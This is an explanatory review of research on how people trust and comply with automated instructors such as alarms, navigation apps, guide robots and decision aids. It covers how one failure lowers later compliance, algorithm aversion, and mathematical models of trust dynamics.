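# Trust and compliance when a machine gives the instructions: the effect of past failures and perceived intent

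## What does it mean to trust an automated instructor, and how is compliance measured?

An automated instructor is any machine that tells a person what to do, such as a smoke alarm, a cockpit warning system, a navigation app, software that directs warehouse workers, a tutoring program or a chatbot. The person must choose whether to follow each instruction, often with little time and little means of checking it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have asked since at least the 1980s why people follow some machines and ignore others, and trust has been much of their answer. In some experiments people stop complying after one wrong instruction, but in others they keep following a machine that has just failed them. Explaining these results requires separate terms for what people think of a machine and what they do when it gives an instruction.

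On 19 November 2023, Shelby Easler, her brother and their partners were driving home to Los Angeles from the Las Vegas Grand Prix, using Google Maps. According to TechSpot, the app warned them that a dust storm was delaying traffic on Interstate 15 and showed another route as 50 minutes faster. They took it, and it led them down a dirt track into the Mojave Desert. About a dozen cars got stuck there, NDTV reported, and Easler's family decided to follow the others. One driver described a damaged car and hours of waiting for a tow (Fox Business, *Multiple cars stranded after Google Maps leads them 'straight into the desert'*). Google apologised and said it would stop sending drivers between Las Vegas and Barstow down those roads. In the summer of 2026, an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*).

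### Trust, compliance and reliance

The group at the turn-off could gain or lose by their choice and could not see the road ahead. Trust matters in such conditions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and could come to harm. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, had earlier defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not one can monitor or control them.

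The two definitions place trust at different stages before action. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Mayer and colleagues describe the opposite case, an employee who does not trust a colleague but cooperates with him because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A warehouse worker may likewise follow the software's route without trusting it, because a supervisor checks every deviation. Easler's group had other cars around them, which could keep even a doubtful driver on the track.

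Trustworthiness, unlike trust, belongs to the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues use the word for the qualities that the trusting person perceives in that party, while Lee and See use it for what the automation can actually do. Trustworthiness also varies by task, so a navigation app may deserve a driver's trust on motorways but not in the desert.

For behaviour, the usual vocabulary comes from Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, who split people's responses to a warning system in two. Compliance means doing what the instructor says when it gives an instruction or warning. Reliance means doing nothing because the instructor is silent, on the assumption that silence means all is well. A night nurse who goes to a bed when the monitor sounds is complying. If she stays at her desk because the monitor is quiet, she is relying on it. Both words describe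 only what an observer can see and, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out, imply nothing about trust as the cause. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any decision to let automation do its work.)

A warning system can give a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no danger, or it can miss a real danger. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety alarms mostly set the threshold very low to avoid misses, which produces many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 occasions in 1,000 are dangerous, and that an alarm sounds on 9 of those 10 and on 99 of the 990 safe ones. It will sound 108 times, and only 9 of those alarms, about 8 percent, will be real. It will stay silent 892 times and be wrong once. Someone who knew these figures would have good reason to doubt any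 single alarm but almost no reason to doubt the system when it stayed silent.

In practice people do not keep the two responses so separate. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* tested the effects of how often alerts were correct and how often silence was correct. People's readiness to act on an alert did not depend on how often silence was correct, but their behaviour during silence did depend on how often alerts were correct, even though that was no guide to whether the silence was correct. False alarms therefore harm both responses. Oddly, the effect on behaviour during silence appeared in what people did and how fast they did it, but not in the confidence they reported.

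### Grounds for trust, and where intent comes in

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories of why one person trusts another and reduced the reasons to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that give someone influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the trusting person believes the other wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. In the paper's example, a highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation may feel no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could do real damage.

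Lee and See match these grounds to performance, purpose and process, which describe what the automation does, why its designers built it, and how it operates. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, put the same pairing as plain questions about reliability, intent and consistency. For a driver with a navigation app it might come out like this:

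| Ground for trusting a person | Counterpart in a machine | What the driver might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Do its routes usually get me there on time? |
| Integrity | Process | Does it choose routes by a method I would accept? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Is it trying to get me home, or to do something else? |

Perceived intent, meaning what a person believes the instructor or those behind it are trying to achieve, falls under purpose. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, and that people may also attribute motives to the machine itself as it grows more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech. So a driver who suspects a motive behind a detour may attribute it to either the company or the app.

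Purpose and benevolence match less closely than they appear to in the table. Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended, whereas benevolence is goodwill towards the person receiving the instruction. The difference hardly matters where designer and user want the same thing, as with a smoke alarm. But an employer may install software to raise the number of parcels packed per hour, and the software can serve that purpose perfectly while the packer reasonably doubts that it is meant to benefit her. Mayer and colleagues also exclude the profit motive from benevolence, which makes the two concepts even harder to match, since companies sell or run most of these machines.

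Lee and See also argue, from research on couples, that trust is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of the other's motives than when it rests on reliable performance alone. If that carries over to machines, the same failure should damage trust more or less depending on what the person thought the machine's purpose was.

### Measuring trust and compliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Alarcon and colleagues used a 17-item scale, with six items on ability, five on benevolence and six on integrity, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One benevolence item reads "The runner really looks out for what is important to me", where the runner is the participant's partner in a game, either a human or a small robot. Someone who strongly disagrees with this about a robot may think the robot is selfish, or may think a robot cannot look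 out for anybody, and both answers get the same score. Other researchers ask a single question at the end of the session, which is quick but cannot show how trust changed during the session.

Trust can also be measured through behaviour. In the same game, participants lent their partner between $1 and $13 of real money in each round, and Alarcon and colleagues treated a larger loan as a sign of more trust. When a machine gives instructions, researchers usually measure the rate of following, which is the number of instructions a person carried out divided by the number the machine gave.

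That rate can overstate the machine's influence, because people sometimes had already decided to do what it instructed. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 126 people tried to work out which of six ships on a screen was hostile, while an automated aid highlighted the likeliest one. Their answers agreed with the aid on 87 percent of trials. But when the aid was right, anyone who ignored it and found the hostile ship themselves also counted as compliant. Patton and colleagues therefore looked separately at the trials on which the aid was wrong, and found that people agreed with it on 71 percent of them.

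Another remedy is to compare behaviour with and without the machine. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* takes up a definition from research on reminders for clinicians:

P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and no S)

Here A is the action, N means the action is necessary, and S means the warning system is in use. Compliance exists when people are more likely to take a necessary action with the system than without it. In this framework, the reverse is reactance, where the warning makes people less likely to act. Suppose clinicians order a needed test 70 percent of the time without a reminder and 85 percent of the time with one. They follow the reminder 85 percent of the time, but it accounts for only 15 percentage points of that rate.

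When the advice is a number, researchers can measure partial compliance. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, a program advises 140, and the person settles on 110. The weight of advice is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 10/40 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is zero. It also doesn't suit an instruction such as "turn left", which a person can't follow a quarter of the way.

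### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or compliance and how often the instructor is right. Overtrust means trusting more than the instructor's reliability warrants. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting less. Their examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills had the opposite problem and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. People can also adjust in the right direction but not far enough. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adapted to how informative a warning light was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment.

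People should follow a machine exactly as often as it is right only if they can tell its good instructions from its bad ones. Suppose someone has to choose between left and right, with advice from an aid that is correct 87.5 percent of the time. If they follow it on a random 87.5 percent of occasions and do the opposite on the rest, they will be right with probability 0.875 × 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.125, or about 78 percent. If they follow it every time, they will be right 87.5 percent of the time. Someone who could spot every error would also follow it 87.5 percent of the time, but would always be right. A compliance rate that matches the machine's reliability therefore does not show how good a person's decisions are.

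### Where stated trust and behaviour part

The figure of 87.5 percent comes from an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), in which 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship past another vessel. Sixteen seconds into each of 40 scenarios, an aid called Caskade recommended a course, and the student had eight seconds to act on it or choose another. The ship had to turn in 32 of the scenarios, and the advice was wrong in four of those. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how imperfect. They complied 76 percent of the time across all the scenarios.

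At the end, the students rated on a ten-point scale how much they had trusted the aid to give accurate advice. The correlation between that rating and their compliance was r = 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in compliance that goes with variation in stated trust. Here that share is about 20 percent, so about 80 percent of the variation in compliance had to do with something else.

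Compliance depended partly on the content of the instruction. The students had learned the rule of the sea that a ship giving way should pass behind the other, which in this task meant turning right. The same students complied with Caskade 82 percent of the time when it correctly advised a right turn, but 61 percent of the time when it correctly advised a left turn, against the rule. Lee and See list workload and confidence in one's own skill among the other factors that can affect whether people act on their trust.

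The exact value of 0.45 matters less than the gap it indicates. Pharmer and colleagues report that a correlation of 0.36 between trust and task score was not significant. It would have been significant with ratings from all 72 students, so these figures probably rest on 30 answers or fewer. With 30, a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.45 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. A single rating is also a noisy measure, which lowers correlations. In their second experiment, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 in the group that saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation and 0.67 in the group that did not. Showing the confidence made no detectable difference to compliance. Even the highest of these correlations leaves more than half the variation unexplained.

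Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found an even weaker link, with no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected behaviour. Trust ratings are therefore a poor measure of compliance, so researchers who stage evacuations with guide robots have to record where people walk as well as what they say about the robot.

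In the experiment with the hostile ships, explanations also raised trust without clearly changing compliance. Half the participants saw a line of text explaining why the aid had picked out a ship. Their average trust was 5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.03 for those who saw no explanation. Compliance was 88 percent with the explanation and 86 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

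## How much does one failed instruction reduce later compliance?

One failed instruction usually makes people less willing to follow a machine, but in some experiments few of them stop and in others about half do. In 2011 there was little evidence on the question. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies of robots from 1996 to 2010. People's trust in a robot correlated with its performance at r = 0.34, but with attributes such as its personality and human likeness at only 0.03. Varying a robot's performance changed trust by 0.71 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect, but only two experiments did this. Almost all the studies measured trust with a single rating after the interaction, so they could not show what people did after a failure. Patton and Wickens found that changes in reliability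 affect trust more than behaviour, so a fall in trust ratings probably overstates the fall in compliance.

### A guide robot that fails once

A simple way to measure how much a failure reduces later compliance is to show one group a machine failing and another group the machine succeeding, then offer it to both groups again. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used this method with a virtual maze that resembled an office building. Online participants chose whether to let a robot guide them to the exit, went through the maze, and then made the same choice for a second maze. The robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds for some participants, but for others it took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

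The experiment had two versions. In the first, which 106 people completed, participants could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the second, with 129 people, the screen showed an emergency message and participants had 60 seconds to leave the building if they wanted to "survive". The figures below come from the 90 people in each version who chose the robot for the first maze. In each version, the robot succeeded for 30 people and failed for 60.

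| Version and first maze | Chose the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, robot succeeded | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, robot failed | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, robot succeeded | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, robot failed | 50% | 35% |

In the emergency version, 47 percentage points fewer people chose the robot again after a failure than after a success. In the bonus version the difference was 13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −4 to 31, so the failure may have had no effect on that choice. Yet trust was much lower after a failure in both versions. Of the 42 people who went back to the failed robot in the bonus version, 20 did not say they trusted it, and 12 of those 20, who had only a dollar at stake, gave curiosity as their reason.

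The stakes may not be the whole explanation. The emergency robot also had waving arms and a sign, and Robinette and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The emergency was also only a game, whereas in the group's 2016 experiment in a real building, people followed a robot that had just failed them.

In the virtual emergency, the people who gave up on the robot made the right choice, because a robot that failed in the first maze always failed in the second. Participants did not know this, but they knew from the introduction that about half of people survived without a robot and that those with a bad robot typically did not. They had also seen the robot fail once, which is strong evidence against a machine with no earlier record.

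How the robot failed made no detectable difference to later compliance. But the two kinds of failure had similar consequences, because the roundabout route took longer than the 60 seconds people had in the emergency version and used up most or all of the bonus in the other version. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether a more serious failure reduces compliance more.

### Bad advice from computers and from people

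Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, let people get used to an adviser before it failed. Participants forecast schedules for hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task, over 14 trials, and the advice on trial 7 was bad. Some received advice from an "advanced computer system" and others from "a person experienced in operating room management". Participants did not generally use one adviser's advice more than the other's, and a difference appeared only after the bad advice.

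According to *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), a press release about the experiment, people rapidly abandoned the computer after bad advice and were much more forgiving of the person. In *Mortal Versus Machine*, a thesis that includes this experiment and two others, Prahl (2018) reports more mildly that, overall, people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice. The milder version is safer to rely on, since people can move less far towards advice without ignoring it.

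*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. Each participant had to choose either their own forecasts or a statistical model's for ten students, and earned $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before choosing, one group saw the model make 15 forecasts, with the right answer after each. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

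People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. In the group that saw both their own forecasts and the model's, participants missed by about 27 percentiles on average and the model by 23. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in themselves fell much less when they saw their own errors, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop could be chance. Among 354 other people who chose between the model and somebody else's forecasts, those who had seen the model's forecasts were also less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the only cause.

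Dietvorst and colleagues also ran two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, in which participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about half that of the participants, and seeing its forecasts had a smaller effect on whether they chose it. As a rough comparison, the phi coefficient (a correlation for two yes-or-no variables) between having seen both sets of forecasts and choosing the model was about −0.38 in the first student study, but about −0.12 and −0.15 in the airline studies. People may be more forgiving when a model is clearly much better than they are, but the studies also differed in other ways, including who took part and how many forecasts counted for the bonus.

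None of these studies measures the effect of a single mistake, because participants saw 10 or 15 imperfect forecasts before they chose. Some of their loss of confidence was justified. In the first student study, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time. Those who had watched it said 28 percent, and the correct figure was about 18 percent. People's estimates for their own forecasts fell from 37 percent to 27 percent after feedback, and the correct figure was about 14 percent. Feedback made people more realistic about both, but it lowered their estimate for the model more. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster then chose the human.

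People do not always start out averse to algorithms. *Theory of Machine* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2017) reports six experiments in which people estimating things such as the popularity of songs followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This fits with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, in which people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. Seeing an error does not always end this preference. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites an experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an "expert system" to a human after seeing it err.

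### The perfect automation schema

The usual explanation for a harsher response to machines is the perfect automation schema, a belief that machines work without error. As Prahl explains it, people expect a machine to be rigid and consistent, and a person to be adaptable but fallible, so at first they follow the machine more. If both then make the same mistake, the machine's mistake surprises them more and does more damage. People may also expect a person to learn from the mistake and a machine to repeat it. In several of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes.

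People can expect too much of machines. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right. But they expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people got about 2. They overestimated both the model and themselves, and proportionally they overestimated themselves more.

The same study casts doubt on the simpler explanation that people reject a model because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right. Among participants who still thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right, 63 percent of those who had not seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. Prahl and Van Swol's result also fits only part of the schema. If people had expected the computer to be perfect, they should have followed it more than the human adviser before trial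 7, but they did not.

People also differ in how strongly they hold such beliefs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separates high expectations of automation from the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after errors. A driver who expects a navigation app to be right nearly every time may still forgive one wrong turn, while a driver who thinks an app either works or is broken will take the same wrong turn as proof that it is broken. If this result holds up, "perfect automation" is a slightly misleading name, because a high opinion of the machine does not by itself make people unforgiving.

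More recent experiments challenge the idea that people forgive machines less than other people. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments with 823 participants in all. The tasks were to assess loan applications, estimate the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans, and judge how reactive containers at a chemical plant were. Each participant received recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert, and then made the final decision. For half of the participants, one recommendation was obviously wrong.

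The failure made people agree with the adviser less and think it less reliable, about equally for all three advisers. Participants also trusted the human most in every task, the opposite of what the schema predicts. In the X-ray task, trust averaged 83 out of 100 for the human and 66 for the AI.

*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) followed trust over time in another online X-ray experiment. Participants read that their adviser was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Trust and use of the advice fell with the errors and recovered afterwards, and forgiveness did not differ between the three advisers. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. The researchers call this pattern an imperfect automation schema. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, in *Imperfect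 Automation Schema*, define it as trust in AI that stays below trust in human experts but falls and recovers in the same way.

Rieger and colleagues point out that their human adviser was a subject expert, unlike the one in earlier work. This could explain why some of the earlier experiments had different results, but not Prahl and Van Swol's, whose human adviser had experience of the job. The 2023 experiment also counts against this explanation, because describing the human as an expert rather than a novice raised trust in general but did not change how much trust fell after an error.

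The newer experiments may have been too small to detect a difference in how readily people forgive humans and machines. The loan task had about 47 people for each combination of adviser and failure, and the wrong recommendation lowered trust by about 4 points on average. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the falls in trust for the human and the AI would have had to differ by about 9 points to reach significance, so the AI could have lost twice as much trust as the human without a significant result. Still, the four experiments had consistent results, which together make a large, general penalty for machines unlikely. The evidence that people follow a machine less after it fails is much stronger than the evidence that they penalize it more than they would a person.

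A failure can matter even when people treat all advisers alike, because they often underestimate good ones to begin with. In the chemical plant task, participants estimated their adviser's reliability at about 75 percent on average, when it was actually 90 or 100 percent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, cites research by Wickens and Dixon in which an automated aid became worse than no aid when its reliability fell below about 70 to 75 percent. People can therefore see an aid that is right 90 percent of the time as barely more useful than no aid.

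### What makes a failure cost more

Errors with worse consequences seem to reduce trust more. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw an AI classify 14 images. Most participants saw it make one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless, and the rest saw none. An earlier group of 117 people had rated how severe each possible mistake was. Average trust at the end, on a five-point scale, was 3.03 after a severe mistake and 3.27 after a minor one.

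One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." It is reasonable to judge a machine by how serious its mistakes are as well as how many it makes. If two classifiers each label 13 of 14 images correctly, but only one of them mislabels a civilian as a threat, people should trust that one less.

The setting can have a similar effect. In Rieger and colleagues' 2022 experiments, one wrong recommendation significantly lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks but not in the loan task, perhaps because people see less danger in a bad loan than in a missed cancer. The maze experiments suggest the same. Freel and colleagues found their largest differences in the military setting, where trust after a severe error on the last image was 0.91 points lower than after a minor one. Each group had only about 23 people, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

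The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. Freel and colleagues found the lowest trust, 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image. But participants rated their trust after the last image, and by then those who saw an early error had seen 13 correct answers since. The result may show only that trust recovers when a machine goes back to being right. One participant, whose classifier got the first image wrong, described first thinking it was a bad tool and later thinking it was a surprisingly good one.

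Freel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors by a robot did more damage at the beginning than at the end. Both results could be right, because an early error can spoil a first impression and a late one is fresh in the memory. The measured effect therefore depends partly on when researchers measure it. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to measure trust or compliance the same number of correct instructions after each error. The maze experiments cannot separate them, because the robot's failure was both the first thing people saw it do and the last thing before they chose again.

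Errors on easy tasks tend to reduce trust more. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, explain this with attribution theory, a theory of how people explain events. People can blame an error on the task if it is hard, but if it is easy, the machine seems to be at fault and likely to err again. They tested this with 657 people who forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies with a system's help. After the system made an error of almost 20 percent, trust averaged 67 out of 100 for cryptocurrencies, the harder task, and 63 for stocks.

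Trust after an error also depends on what people believe about the system, and its name can affect those beliefs. In Candrian and Scherer's first experiment, 286 people forecast students' grades over 12 rounds. Half read that their system was an "AI" that learned from data, and half that it was an "algorithmic" system that followed fixed rules. Both groups saw identical forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in round 6, when the system was off by more than 20 percent. Trust after the error was 67 out of 100 for the "AI" and 57 for the "algorithmic" system. It then rose by about 2.4 points a round for the "AI" and 1.6 for the "algorithmic" system. People thought the rule-based system was more likely to make a similar error again, which supports the part of the schema about machines repeating their mistakes.

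The difference was smaller in the later experiments, at 66 against 59 with stocks and 68 against 65 with cryptocurrencies, and the cryptocurrency difference was not significant. Candrian and Scherer conclude that the name stops mattering when the task is hard, but their data do not establish this, because the gap for stocks was not significantly larger than the gap for cryptocurrencies. In a third experiment with 561 people, which also tested explanations for the error, the figures were 65 for the "AI" system and 60 for the "algorithmic" one. The names always came with descriptions of how the systems worked, so the descriptions may have had more effect than the names. Rieger and colleagues also compared an AI with a conventional system and found no difference in how people forgave the two systems.

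For warning systems, the effect also depends on whether the failure is a false alarm or a miss. In principle, a false alarm should mainly reduce compliance and a miss mainly reliance, although false alarms reduced both in the visual scanning experiments described earlier. Freel and colleagues tested only false alarms, partly because people in their preliminary work had reacted differently to misses. They cite research by Kocielnik and colleagues suggesting that people put up with false alarms when they think ignoring a real one would have serious consequences. This would explain why someone may keep a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they make toast but switch off an app that sends needless reminders.

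People usually experience far more false alarms than misses, so false alarms can do more total damage to trust even if each miss does more. The imaginary alarm in the previous section produced 99 false alarms and one miss in 1,000 occasions. The miss would have to reduce trust 99 times as much as the average false alarm for the two kinds of error to do equal damage.

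## How can the change in trust after each outcome be calculated?

Counting errors in this way assumes that every false alarm lowers trust by the same amount, whenever it happens. Several researchers have instead written equations in which a person's trust after an outcome depends on their trust before it. One can use these equations to calculate how much a failure should lower trust and how many successes should restore it. Predicting compliance also requires knowing how well people think they would do without the machine.

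### Lee and Moray's time-series model

John Lee and Neville Moray published one of these equations in 1992. They fitted it to trust ratings from people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the equation for fighter pilots and print the original, which simplifies to:

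trust now = 0.57 × last trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

Trust runs from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. Fault codes from 1 to 4 represent errors of 15 to 35 percent in carrying out the operator's setting.

If the plant runs steadily at a performance of 80 with no faults (a fault size of 0), trust settles at 9.1. A single fault of size 3 lowers trust by 0.74 × 3, or 2.2 points, to 6.9. On the next trial, with the fault gone, trust rises to 8.7, and on the one after that to 8.9. (The term for the last fault has a plus sign because last trust already includes the whole drop, and this term cancels part of it.) If the fault also cuts performance to 60 for that one trial, trust falls to 5.7 and then rises to 8.3. If the fault is permanent but performance stays at 80, trust gradually falls to 6.0 and stays there.

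The equation goes back only one trial. Lee and Moray tried including earlier trials, but according to Raeth and Reising this did not improve the fit. Older events still affect trust a little, because each trust value includes 57 percent of the previous one.

The equation is linear, so a fault of size 3 lowers trust by 2.2 points whether it occurs on the first trial or the hundredth. It can also give values outside the scale. At a performance of 100 with no faults, for example, trust would settle at 11.4 out of 10.

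### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model without these two problems. It is based on three regularities from earlier experiments. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) calls them continuity (trust depends on what it was a moment ago), negativity bias (failures change trust more than successes do) and stabilization (trust settles down as a person gains experience with the same machine).

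The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can think of α as the weight of a person's good experience with the machine and β as the weight of the bad. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The amounts and the starting values differ from person to person.

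A person with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust level of 8/10, or 0.80. A failure that adds 4 to β lowers trust to 8/14, or 0.57. If each success adds 1 to α, trust returns to 0.80 after 16 successes, at 24/30.

A failure would change this person's trust more than a success even if both had equal weight. With steps of 1 for both, a success would raise trust from 0.80 to 0.82, while a failure would lower it to 0.73. Someone who expects a machine to succeed learns more from a failure than from another success, so a larger reaction to failure is not in itself a bias, but the extra weight (4 instead of 1 in the example) does need a psychological explanation.

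A failure lowers trust less when the person has more experience with the machine. Someone with α = 80 and β = 20 also has a trust of 0.80, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.77. This fits the idea that an early failure does more damage than a late one. Full recovery still takes 16 successes, because each success also raises the experienced person's trust by less.

The model also gives the level at which trust settles in the long run. If the machine is right with probability r, and each success adds s to α and each failure adds f to β, trust approaches:

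r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With equal steps this is r, so trust ends up matching reliability. With steps of 1 after a success and 4 after a failure, trust in a machine that is right 90 percent of the time ends up at 0.69, and the machine would have to be right 94 percent of the time to keep trust at 0.80. People who weigh failures more heavily would therefore undertrust a good machine however long they used it.

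### How well the models predict real ratings

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while a detector warned them of threats in the drones' images. The detector was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated typical values for the model from the other 38 people, then adjusted them to fit the person's first ten ratings. They used the model to predict the remaining ratings, correcting it with one new rating every tenth trial.

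On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.072 (a root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight). The error was 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for Optimo, a 2015 model that infers trust from a robot's performance and its supervisor's behaviour. For most people, the step was larger after a failure than after a success.

An error of 7 points in 100 is small, but the comparison favoured the Beta model. Guo and Yang gave all three models only the machine's record, so Optimo lacked the behavioural data it normally uses. They also did not test the simplest forecast, that trust stays at the person's last rating. That forecast might have done well, since most people's trust levelled off. The Beta model was also more accurate when people rated their trust more often, with an error of 0.059 for a rating every second trial and 0.085 for one every 25 trials.

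Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down throughout, and another "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the detector did. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, using a linear model with separate settings for good and bad performance. They asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors and to report every rise or fall in their trust. About 59 percent responded to good and bad spells at similar speeds, 33 percent lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8 percent (about four people) did the reverse. If these proportions are typical, the person in the worked example, who needs 16 successes to make up for one failure, belongs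 to a sizeable minority.

The groups are only approximate, though. In the model fitted to people who lost trust quickly, the coefficient on performance is negative, so within a good or bad spell, trust falls slightly as the search improves. Still, the group models had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everybody. Two of the three even did better than models fitted to individuals, which Williams and colleagues attribute to people behaving differently in the second session than in the first. They also found, as Lee and Moray had, that including data from more than one step back made little difference.

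*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) instead estimates the probability that a person is in a hidden state of high trust. The median estimate rose as people's own trust ratings increased from 1 to 10. This is evidence that the model ranks levels of trust correctly, but it does not show how large the model's errors are.

A larger experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, suggests that people adjust too little after each outcome. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to work with one simulated AI on three tasks. The AI was right 30 percent of the time at checking grammar, 60 percent at planning travel and 90 percent at answering questions about images. Before each trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Afterwards, they saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of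 being right next time.

Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with a Beta model that gives successes and failures equal weight. To measure how firmly each person held their first estimate, they asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. People then changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the model. For example, someone who should have gone from 0.80 to 0.73 after an error would have gone to about 0.76.

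Biswas and colleagues estimated a single rate for successes and failures together, so this does not contradict Guo and Yang's finding that failures affect trust more than successes do. The standard of comparison came from people's responses to hypothetical questions, and they may have exaggerated how much one answer would change their minds, so the result does not necessarily mean that people are stubborn.

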